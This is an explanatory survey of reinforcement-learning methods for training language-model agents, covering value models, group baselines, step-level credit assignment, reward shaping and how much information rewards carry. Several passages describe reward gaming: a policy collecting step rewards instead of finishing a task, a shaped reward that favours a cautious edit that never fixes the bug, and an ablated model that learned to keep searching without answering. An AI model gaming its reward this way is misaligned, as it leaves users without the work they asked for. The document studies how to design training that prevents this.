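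The third measure deals with instability. The value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and Hou and colleagues traced most of the problem to its attention layers, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. SAO freezes those layers and trains the rest of the value model. The reasoning is that the original language model can already pick out the relevant parts of a text, so the value model only has to learn what they imply about the reward.

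Finally, SAO changes how advantages pass through tool outputs. PPO for language models calculates the change in predicted reward from each token to the next. In the bug-fixing episode, this would include a prediction at every token in the list of files that the shell printed. SAO skips from the last token of one action to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of next action}) - V(\text{last token of this action})$$

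If the value model predicts a 25% chance of success at the end of the search command and 30% once the agent has the file list, the command's last token gets a $\delta$ of 0.05. This method avoids predictions in the middle of a tool output. But a lucky or unlucky output still changes the prediction that follows it, so the environment's randomness remains in $\delta$, although Hou and colleagues write that the method filters it out.

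SAO also borrows a way of setting $\lambda$ from VAPO, a 2025 method that uses a value model for long reasoning. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the result of an episode has less than 1% of its weight left 100 tokens before the end. VAPO's approach is to make $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the episode. With the constant that SAO uses, the formula is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}$$

The result then reaches the first token with about half its weight, whether the episode has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The value model trains with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the final reward.

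### How much of SAO's gain comes from the value model?

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with a Python interpreter and, in a separate run, on software tasks. Every method used 128 episodes per update, which for GRPO meant eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The first four columns are maths benchmarks, with Python available.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
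| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with double-sided masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

On the maths benchmarks, SAO beats plain GRPO by an average of 15.9 points. Adding the masking to GRPO accounts for 11.9 of those points, and replacing groups with single episodes and a value model accounts for the other 4.0. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and the table gives its last score before that. SAO and GRPO with masking ran for much longer, so the masking probably helped mainly by letting training continue. These two methods were about equal until roughly update 400, when SAO moved ahead.

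SAO's 2.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 14 of the benchmark's 500 problems and could be due to chance. But SAO also led on all four maths benchmarks, by a similar margin each time.

SAO outperformed GRPO less consistently without the special measures for training its value model. With one value update instead of two, SAO beat GRPO with masking on AIME 2025 (95.0 against 93.5) but scored slightly lower on BeyondAIME (69.8 against 70.8). With the attention layers unfrozen, SAO scored lower than GRPO with masking on AIME 2025 (90.6) and higher on BeyondAIME (74.5). Without the masking, VAPO collapsed after about 90 updates, so a value model alone didn't make asynchronous training stable.

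They also tried a baseline that takes much less compute, the mean of the last eight rewards on the same task. The model trained with it scored 79.8 on AIME 2025, no better than before reinforcement learning. A task may not come up again for many updates, so the saved rewards can come from a much older policy.

Hou and colleagues imitated learning from users, who give feedback on only one response, with a writing task in which a judge model twice changed the style it rewarded. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because after each change that average still included rewards for the old style. The experiment supports using a value model when the reward changes over time, but the preference was simulated and the task had no long episodes.

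### Li²SAO: what happens without value pretraining

Hou and colleagues' pretrained value model isn't public, so in *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the retailer JD.com tested how well the method works without it. Their version, LiSAO, starts the value model as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains it for ten updates before the policy begins to learn. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 updates on maths problems, where the models either wrote a single answer or worked over up to 16 turns with a Python interpreter. The scores are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions.

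| Method | Single answer, update 100 | Single answer, update 500 | With Python, update 100 | With Python, update 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

GRPO was far ahead of LiSAO at first in both settings. By the end, it led by 1.7 points on single answers and trailed by 1.4 with Python. Bai and colleagues conclude that groups suit single-answer reasoning and value models suit agents. The final differences are weak evidence for this, because each amounts to between one and two of the 90 competition problems. LiSAO also used double-sided masking while GRPO used ordinary clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. In the SAO experiments, changing from clipping to masking mattered more than the value model did.

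The early gap is much clearer, and the value model's accuracy helps to explain it. A standard measure of that accuracy is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $V$ is the prediction and $G$ is the reward still to come. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. When the policy began to learn, LiSAO's value model scored about −3 on single answers and −5 with Python, so constant guessing would have been far better. It took until about update 30 on single answers and 36 with Python to reach zero. With Python, it then improved from about 0.1 at update 50 to 0.4 at update 200, and over the same period LiSAO began to catch up with GRPO.

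On single answers, though, LiSAO fell behind only after about update 50, when the value model was already better than always guessing the same value. Bai and colleagues suggest that separate baselines help little within one written solution, but that an agent's episode contains distinct events, such as a useful tool call followed by a mistake, that a value model can tell apart.

Li²SAO uses both kinds of baseline in turn. Training starts with groups of eight attempts at each task, and the policy learns from ordinary GRPO advantages. Meanwhile, the value model learns to predict each reward minus its group's mean. It can't do this well just by recognising which tasks are easy, so it has to learn what distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A further loss penalises it when it gives a failed attempt a higher final prediction than a successful one.

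After at least 60 updates, the program checks whether the value model explains more than 20% of the variance in these differences and ranks more than 65% of the pairs correctly. Once the value model has met both thresholds for ten updates in a row, or at update 150 at the latest, training switches permanently to one episode per task. In the experiments, training switched at update 142 on single answers and at update 137 with Python, so groups supplied the training signal for more than a quarter of each run.

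Li²SAO had the highest average score in every column of the table. Its lead over LiSAO is good evidence that the value model's slow start was a problem, since both methods use the same masking and the same procedure after the switch. Its final lead over GRPO was larger on single answers (3.4 points) than with Python (2.8). That doesn't fit the idea that value models help mainly with agents, but GRPO's lack of masking makes this comparison hard to interpret too.

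### FlashREINFORCE: neither a group nor a value model

A single episode per task doesn't require a value model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a November paper from NVIDIA, use the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. With $B$ episodes of $B$ different tasks,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j.$$

This baseline ignores task difficulty. If the batch mean is 0.3, every failure gets −0.3, even on a task that the policy can't solve. When all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail such a task, they contribute nothing to the update, but with the batch mean, each failure lowers the probability of whatever the agent tried. These changes cancel out over many attempts, so they add noise but not bias. The benefit is that each update covers more tasks.

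Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version used 128 problems with one answer each and subtracted the batch mean. The other used 32 problems with four answers each and subtracted the group mean. Everything else was the same. Across 30 evaluations on AIME 2024 and 2025 over almost 4,000 updates, the batch mean was ahead by an average of 0.43 points, though the group mean was ahead by 0.22 in the last seven. Scores typically moved by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so the two methods were effectively equal.

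This is the cleanest comparison in the three papers, but its tasks favoured the batch mean. The model initially solved each of the 1,460 training problems between 20% and 80% of the time. If success rates were spread evenly over that range, differences in difficulty would account for only 12% of the variance in rewards, so ignoring them would do little harm. The problems also had single answers and involved no tools. The result shows that groups aren't essential, but it doesn't show that a batch mean works as well for agents on tasks of very uneven difficulty.

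FlashREINFORCE did do well on agent tasks, though the comparisons were less controlled. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on maths with Python averaged 37.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for one trained with GRPO. The GRPO model stopped using Python within about 200 updates, while the FlashREINFORCE model still made more than three calls per problem. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, FlashREINFORCE succeeded 96.5% of the time in unfamiliar rooms. An earlier paper had reported 76.8% for GRPO and 86.3% for another method with one episode per task. The GRPO runs lacked the other changes in FlashREINFORCE, so these results don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

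One of those changes is to divide each episode's contribution by its length. Suppose a batch of eight has two passes of 2,000 tokens and six failures of 4,000. Each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the advantages sum to zero over the episodes. But if every token has equal weight, the passes total 0.75 × 4,000 = 3,000 and the failures −0.25 × 24,000 = −6,000. When Hu and colleagues switched a stable run to equal weight per token, the average response grew from about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens in about 150 updates, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 19% to 45%. With division by length, that share stayed at about 17%.

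Liu and colleagues removed this same division from GRPO because it weakens the penalty on each token of a long failure. Here, the weaker penalty kept training stable. Hu and colleagues suggest that the division may be less necessary when attempts are compared within a group, since attempts at one problem often have similar lengths and their weights roughly balance. Agents' attempts at the same task can differ far more in length.

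The other main change is to drop whole episodes instead of single tokens. FlashREINFORCE measures how far each token's probability has moved since generation, averages this over the episode, and discards the episode if the average is too high. When Hu and colleagues applied the same test to individual tokens, training went well until it collapsed at around update 1,200. SAO masks individual tokens and ran stably for about a thousand updates, which is too short a run to rule out a similar collapse. It might well last longer, though, because it uses a different test with much looser limits.

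Hu and colleagues present FlashREINFORCE as a way to save compute, not as the strongest method for every task. They acknowledge that a value model could assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long episode, which FlashREINFORCE doesn't attempt.

### Which tasks favour which baseline?

Developers haven't settled on one answer. DeepSeek kept GRPO for the specialist models in DeepSeek-V4's training pipeline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai stayed with SAO for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and still trained on compacted segments of long episodes. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a large jump in its benchmark scores. But Z.ai also trained it for much longer and on more varied environments, so the jump doesn't show how much the value model contributed.

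No one has yet compared all three baselines on long software tasks with the same masking and the same number of episodes. Until someone does, the choice must depend mostly on features of the task and the training run.

| Feature | Better choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short attempts of similar length, in an environment that is easy to reset | Group | Little waiting, and no value model to train |
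| Attempts that differ greatly in duration | Value model or batch mean | Each episode can enter training when it finishes |
| Only one attempt possible, as with a real user | Value model or batch mean | There is nothing to form a group from |
| Episodes cut into pieces by compaction | Value model | It can make a new prediction at the start of each piece |
| Tasks of very uneven difficulty | Group or value model | A batch mean ignores how hard each task is |
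| A short training run without a pretrained value model | Group or batch mean | The value model may need a hundred or more updates to become useful |
| Too little memory for a second network | Group or batch mean | Neither requires one |

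## How can single steps of a long episode get credit or blame?

In one failed attempt at the empty-table bug, the agent opens the export module and works out that the code assumes at least one row, but writes a fix that leaves out the header. In one passing attempt, it spends ten turns reading the code that imports tables before it opens the right file. Because GRPO gives every token of an episode the same advantage, the update makes the correct diagnosis less likely and the detour more likely. With dozens of turns per episode, these errors in assigning credit can take a long time to average out.

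Failed attempts contain plenty to learn from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts at several long tasks from a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts had no successes. Human annotators and a strong language model found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, though by a generous standard under which an action could count just for being valid.

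A value model can tell steps apart, as in PPO, but most recent methods try to do so without one.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

If two attempts reach the same situation and then act differently, their results are evidence about the two actions. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built a method called GiGPO on this idea. It searches the finished attempts at a task for environment states that occur more than once, and treats all the actions taken in such a state as a small group. Each action's return $R_t$ is the discounted reward still to come, and its step advantage is

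$$A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns from state $s$. GiGPO adds a multiple of this to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another clicks "next page" and never finds the product. The page occurs three times in all, twice in the first attempt. With an illustrative discount of 0.95 per action, the advantages are:

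| Action on the results page | Actions until the purchase | Return | Step advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second item (wrong) | 3 more | 0.857 | +0.60 |
| First item (right) | 1 more | 0.950 | +0.81 |
| Next page | Never buys | 0 | −1.41 |

The wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Its advantage differs from the right click's only because of the discount, so with $\gamma = 1$ the two would be equal.

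GiGPO uses the same episodes as GRPO, and the matching adds less than 0.002% to the training time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, with groups of eight attempts and three runs each. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models, and its last row is their own method, ECPO.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
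| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 52.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 87.5 | 90.8 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 |

These benchmarks suit GiGPO because agents keep returning to the same rooms and pages. In a code repository, all attempts share the same files until the first edit, but by then one agent may have found the bug while another has read nothing relevant. Grouping steps by the state of the files therefore compares agents that know different things. Requiring identical histories would avoid this, but would leave most steps with no others to compare against. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compromise by placing each step in several groups that require different amounts of matching history, then combining the advantages from each group.

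### One lucky attempt in a small group

Li and colleagues found a weakness in GiGPO's small groups. In their example from ALFWorld, eight attempts pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. Without discounting, the mean return is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The advantages for the seven uses of A add up to −0.38, while the single use of B gets +0.38. The net effect of the step advantages is to push the policy away from an action that worked six times out of seven and towards one that it tried once.

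This is mostly noise, although Li and colleagues call it a bias. If B had failed, its advantage would have been −1.73, so over many visits the policy would choose B less often unless B succeeded more than about 82% of the time. But a rare action may not come up again for many updates. The problem also grows as the policy improves, because it comes to choose one action in each state and samples the others only occasionally. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training.

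ECPO makes two corrections. It first moves the average return of each action, $\bar G_u$, towards the mean for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa \mu_s}{n_u + \kappa}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of times the action occurred, and $\kappa = 2$. B's average falls from 1 to 0.917, while A's barely changes, from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then multiplies the step advantage by a reliability weight, which is roughly the share of the variance in returns that the choice of action explains. That share is only 2% here, so the step advantage almost disappears. Most of this reduction comes from the weight. ECPO also divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted averages, which enlarges the gap again, so without the weight B would get +1.34.

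On ALFWorld, each correction alone raised the smaller model's success rate from 87.5% to just under 90%, and the two together raised it to 92.7%. The larger model gained only 1.1 points. The number of attempts per task made a bigger difference than either correction, as GiGPO's success rate with the smaller model was 71.9% with four attempts instead of eight.

### Rewards for each turn

Developers can also reward steps directly, with *process rewards*. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) generated 422 tool environments and built each task around a reference sequence of tool calls. A task has several stages, and the reward for a stage, $r_t$, is 1 if the agent's calls include every reference call with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise.

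Their algorithm, TARA, compares each attempt with the others at the same stage. It standardises two quantities within the group and adds them:

$$A_t = A^{\text{local}}_t + \lambda A^{\text{future}}_t$$

The local part comes from $r_t$, and the future part comes from $r_t$ multiplied by the discounted rewards of later stages, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Because of the multiplication, a stage that earns no reward gets no credit for later rewards. For example, an agent that books the wrong restaurant and then correctly sends out the invitations gets no credit at the booking stage for the invitations.

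The method's weakness is that it treats any departure from the reference as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues prove that if some attempt in the group followed the reference, a departure never gets a positive advantage, however well the episode goes afterwards. They present this as protection against rewarding mistakes that happen to be followed by success, but the proof also covers valid alternatives to the reference.

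A rubric can credit steps on more than one route to a solution. In *TRCA*, a language model writes three lists for each type of task before training, and no judge model runs during training. The lists cover evidence the agent should find, operations it should complete, and invalid actions. For the empty-table bug, evidence might include the code of the export function, and a completed operation might be a program run that no longer crashes.

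TRCA combines two rewards from these lists. The first scores each step separately, so an agent that opens the export module three times is rewarded three times. The second rewards each item only once. TRCA then compares steps taken in similar states, much as GiGPO does. When every attempt in a group fails, the training signal comes entirely from the rubric. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with competing methods.

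### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A policy that earns rewards for steps may come to prefer collecting them to finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to rule this out. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and adds the following reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

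Over a whole episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of added reward for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from simple rescaling of the original reward.

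Suppose that, for the empty-table bug, the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has opened the export module, 0.7 once the crash is gone, and 0 at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, opening the module adds 0.3 to the reward and stopping the crash adds another 0.4. Submitting then subtracts 0.7, so a failed attempt still ends with a total of 0 and a passing one with 1. An agent that undoes its edit loses the 0.4, so it can't gain reward by repeatedly making and undoing the edit.

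The final zero is essential in finite-length episodes, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. If the agent could keep the 0.7, a cautious edit that always stops the crash but never passes the tests would earn 0.7. A thorough rewrite that passes 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing would earn 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51 on average, so the best policy would be to make the cautious edit, which never fixes the bug.

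TRCA's second reward is a difference in potential, but the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episodes a policy tends to produce, and that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes.

With $\gamma = 1$, shaping has no effect on plain GRPO if all attempts start from the same state, because every attempt's total reward changes by the same amount and subtracting the group mean removes the change. Shaping has an effect only if the algorithm credits each step separately. If a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, shaping lowers that sum by exactly $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential works as a baseline. *TACO* (2026) applies shaping to tool calls by testing, before and after a call, what outcome reward the model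 would earn. Because it uses the result with GRPO's normalisation, the paper treats the theorem as a "soundness argument" and claims no exact guarantee.

The theorem also concerns only the best policy, which a real training run may never reach. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states.

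### Credit from a better-informed copy of the model

Step credit can also come from the model itself, if the training program shows it information that it won't have in use. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, do this for search agents. After an episode, they give a copy of the model the correct answer $y^*$ and calculate how likely it would have been to write each turn. The turn's score is

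$$s_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, y^*) - \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

They derive this from Bayes' rule. A good episode $\tau$ for question $x$ should make the right answer more probable, and

$$\frac{p(y^* \mid x, \tau)}{p(y^* \mid x)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid x, y^*)}{p(\tau \mid x)}.$$

The left side is impractical to calculate because it requires summing over every way of reaching the answer. The right side splits into one factor per turn, and each turn's score is the logarithm of its factor.

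The derivation is loose because the score leaves out the probabilities of the search results, which contain the evidence for the answer. An agent that doesn't know the answer provides no evidence for it by choosing a query. It is safer to read $s_t$ as a measure of whether an informed agent would be more likely to take the same step. The score can therefore penalise exploration. An agent that already knew the fix for the empty-table bug might never search for "export", so a sensible search would get a low score.

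PBSD uses the scores cautiously. It multiplies the episode's GRPO advantage $A$ by

$$w_t = 1 + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,\operatorname{clip}\big(\tanh(s_t/0.1),\, -0.1,\, 0.1\big).$$

Turns that fit the answer get up to 10% more reinforcement in a successful episode and up to 10% less punishment in a failed one. A score of 0.01, or a 1% change in probability, is enough to reach this 10% limit. Scores very close to zero are mostly noise, so PBSD leaves the weight at 1 for those turns.

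Tian and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on 7,500 search episodes. Reinforcement learning used 575 synthetic questions, with eight attempts at each and up to 300 turns per attempt. All methods had the same data, number of episodes, context length and learning-rate schedule. PBSD also had to run the network again to score the turns, so total compute was not equal.

| Training | 200 held-out questions | 300 BrowseComp questions |
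| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.8% | 29.8% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.3% |
| PBSD | 40.9% | 35.8% |

PBSD beat GRPO by about five questions in the first set and ten in the second, and its filter settings were the ones that scored best on these same questions. The difference was larger on the full BrowseComp benchmark with a longer context, where GRPO lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 44.7% to 40.1%, while PBSD raised it to 46.2%.

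Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, gives the informed copy a written skill, such as a list of subgoals, instead of the answer. Li also takes earlier turns into account. The method keeps a running belief $B_k$ that the episode will succeed, starting from the group's success rate $B_0$:

$$\operatorname{logit} B_k = \operatorname{logit} B_0 + \sum_{j \le k} \gamma^{k-j} e_j, \qquad \operatorname{logit} u = \log \frac{u}{1-u}$$

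Here $e_j$ is the difference in log-probability for turn $j$. A turn's credit depends on how much it changes the belief. For the empty-table bug, $B_0$ is 0.25. Evidence of +1 in the first turn raises the belief to 0.48, a change of 0.23. If the belief were already 0.95, the same evidence would add only 0.03 (leaving out the discount).

On ALFWorld, with the same data and training budget, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.1% with AgentOPSD and 81.2% with GRPO. With $e_k$ alone, the model reached 82.8%, so most of the gain depended on the running belief. GRPO reached 88.3% when it had the written skills in both training and testing, so AgentOPSD did about as well without needing them at test time.

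### Adjusting the episode's own advantage

An agent that summarises its history when the context fills up has to decide what mattered. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, ask it to cite the important turns in each summary, and use the citations to rescale the episode's advantage. An agent could simply cite everything, so the training program checks the citations against other attempts at the same question:

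- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successes and no failures cite a similar turn, and no extra if a failure cites one too.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite a similar turn.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% with Self-Credit and 33.3% with GRPO. But the GRPO agent couldn't summarise its history and averaged 13 turns per question, compared with 39 for Self-Credit. SUPO, which uses summaries but treats all turns alike, is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 41 turns and scored 36.9%. The difference between Self-Credit and SUPO is about eight of the 83 test questions.

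*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds credit to the episode's advantage instead of multiplying the advantage by it. A judge model labels each turn on three separate questions, because one turn can be both good and bad. In the paper's example, an agent that has to remove a song from every playlist deletes it from one but overlooks another playlist it has already seen.

Progress earns $p = 0.5$ and good use of known information earns $a = 0.3$, while a setback or a misuse of information gives −0.6. The turn's credit is the larger gain plus the worse loss:

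$$u = \max(p, a, 0) + \min(p, a, 0)$$

The playlist turn therefore gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The third label, compliance, only sets an upper limit. A turn that breaks a core requirement gets −0.9 whatever else it achieves, and a turn that causes an execution error can't get more than −0.1. ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

In the failed attempt at the empty-table bug, the advantage is −0.54 (ProCAP's standard deviation divides by $G - 1$). If the average credit is 0.2, the correct diagnosis, with a credit of 0.5, ends up at −0.24, and the faulty edit, with a credit of −0.1, at −0.84. Training still discourages the diagnosis, but much less than the edit. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO's part is zero and the judge alone determines the update.

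Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld and on ClawGym, a set of office, technical and analysis tasks. Each run had 100 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. They also tested the models on PinchBench, which they did not use for training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored an average of 46.3 with GRPO and 50.4 with ProCAP, while the 9-billion-parameter model scored 55.2 with GRPO and 65.1 with ProCAP.

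The number of episodes was the same, but ProCAP used more compute because its 27-billion-parameter judge reads every turn. The policy may also benefit from the knowledge of this more capable model. The judge agreed with another AI's labels 74% of the time. The smaller model completed between 49.7% and 54.5% of AppWorld tasks, depending on whether the judge saw later turns and the agent's reasoning, compared with 49.4% for GRPO.

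### Is denser credit better?

Many methods that give credit to single steps have done worse than GRPO. The table includes four that the papers above use as baselines. G2PO merges attempts into a graph of shared states, TRIAGE has a judge assign each turn one of four roles, and RLSD and StepOPSD use a better-informed copy of the model.

| Method | Source of step credit | Test | Score | GRPO | Tested by |
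| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | GAIA (research questions) | 13.3 | 34.3 | Yin and colleagues |
| G2PO | Repeated states | ProCAP's average, 4 billion parameters | 40.5 | 46.3 | Zhong and colleagues |
| TRIAGE | Model judge | ProCAP's average, 4 billion parameters | 44.5 | 46.3 | Zhong and colleagues |
| RLSD | Informed copy | 300 BrowseComp questions | 28.3 | 32.3 | Tian and colleagues |
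| StepOPSD | Informed copy | ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | 73.4 | 75.0 | Li |

These results come from researchers who were promoting a rival method and may have tuned the others less carefully. The rankings also change with the model. TRIAGE beat GRPO by 4.5 points on a 9-billion-parameter model, and GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.9 points on BrowseComp-Plus using Qwen3-32B.

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who removed parts of their own methods. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded each stage only for its own result, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 27.9% before training and 30.1% after training with GRPO. Adding credit for later stages without the gate raised the score to 28.2%, and only the full method, at 32.4%, beat GRPO. Without its filter for weak scores, PBSD fell from 40.9% to 34.9% on the held-out questions, below GRPO's 38.3%. When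 Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts, Qwen3-8B fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, just below GRPO's 27.7%. The model had learned to keep searching without committing to an answer.

Unreliable step credit can therefore be worse than none, and making it reliable often takes extra compute, which a developer could instead use for more attempts per task. None of these comparisons gave GRPO additional attempts to match the compute used by a judge or by the extra scoring passes, so they don't show which use of the same compute works better.

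## How much experience does training need, and what lowers the cost?

An attempt at the empty-table bug might take 20,000 tokens, dozens of commands and a test run. At the end, a pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question, which can carry at most one bit of information. It carries less if the answer is predictable. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

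$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information in a pass/fail result is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.81 at 25%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. A rare pass is informative (4.3 bits at 5%), but the many expected failures lower the average. The eight attempts at the bug, with their 25% success rate, give at most 6.5 bits for about 160,000 tokens.

By this measure, a model gets much more information from learning from text. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, explains that a model gains $-\log_2 p$ bits when training shows it the right token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If $p$ is one in 100,000, the model gains 16.6 bits. It would gain about 0.0002 bits on average if it were told only whether its own guess was right.

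In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord warns about what this means for the economics of AI. Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits of information late in pretraining, while an RL episode of 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord calls these upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the available information, and much internet text isn't worth absorbing.

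If rewards deliver so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. One run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest adapter, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model.

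### What a few bits can do

Limited information can still produce a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of choosing the best of eight trained models, which takes at most three bits even though the best may be far better than the rest. A single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) came close to this extreme in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through only 13 parameters, 208 bits in all. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Part of the gain may come from answer format, because the untrained model scored 88% under another evaluation set-up in the same paper. But averaged over six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised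 the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reward can teach a model a lot with few bits because every bit concerns whether the task succeeds, whereas most bits in pretraining go toward predicting details that don't affect success. A bit about the model's own behaviour can therefore be more useful than a bit of someone else's text.

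The essay supports this by observing that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no new information for it. The new information is which attempts passed, and *sft v rl* (2025) notes that filtering attempts this way brings the information back to a constant amount per attempt. Both methods therefore get about the same number of bits. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, which may explain its advantage.

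The argument from targeting is limited, as the essay points out, because a few bits are enough only if the model can already nearly do the task. They could select a good way of fixing bugs from those the model sometimes tries, but they couldn't teach it Python. This is why developers put so much text and so many recorded agent episodes into the earlier stages of training.

### Reported budgets

The table gives the size of several runs, some from experiments described earlier. The total number of episodes is the number of updates multiplied by the number of episodes per update.

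| Run | Task | Updates | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProCAP | Apps and office work | 100 | 12,800 |
| MOLT, computer-use agent | Operating a desktop | 428 | 54,784 |
| MOLT, tool agent | Maths with Python | 1,464 | 187,392 |
| Pu and colleagues | Simulated apps | 90 | 259,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Single answers | 10,400 | 5.3 million |

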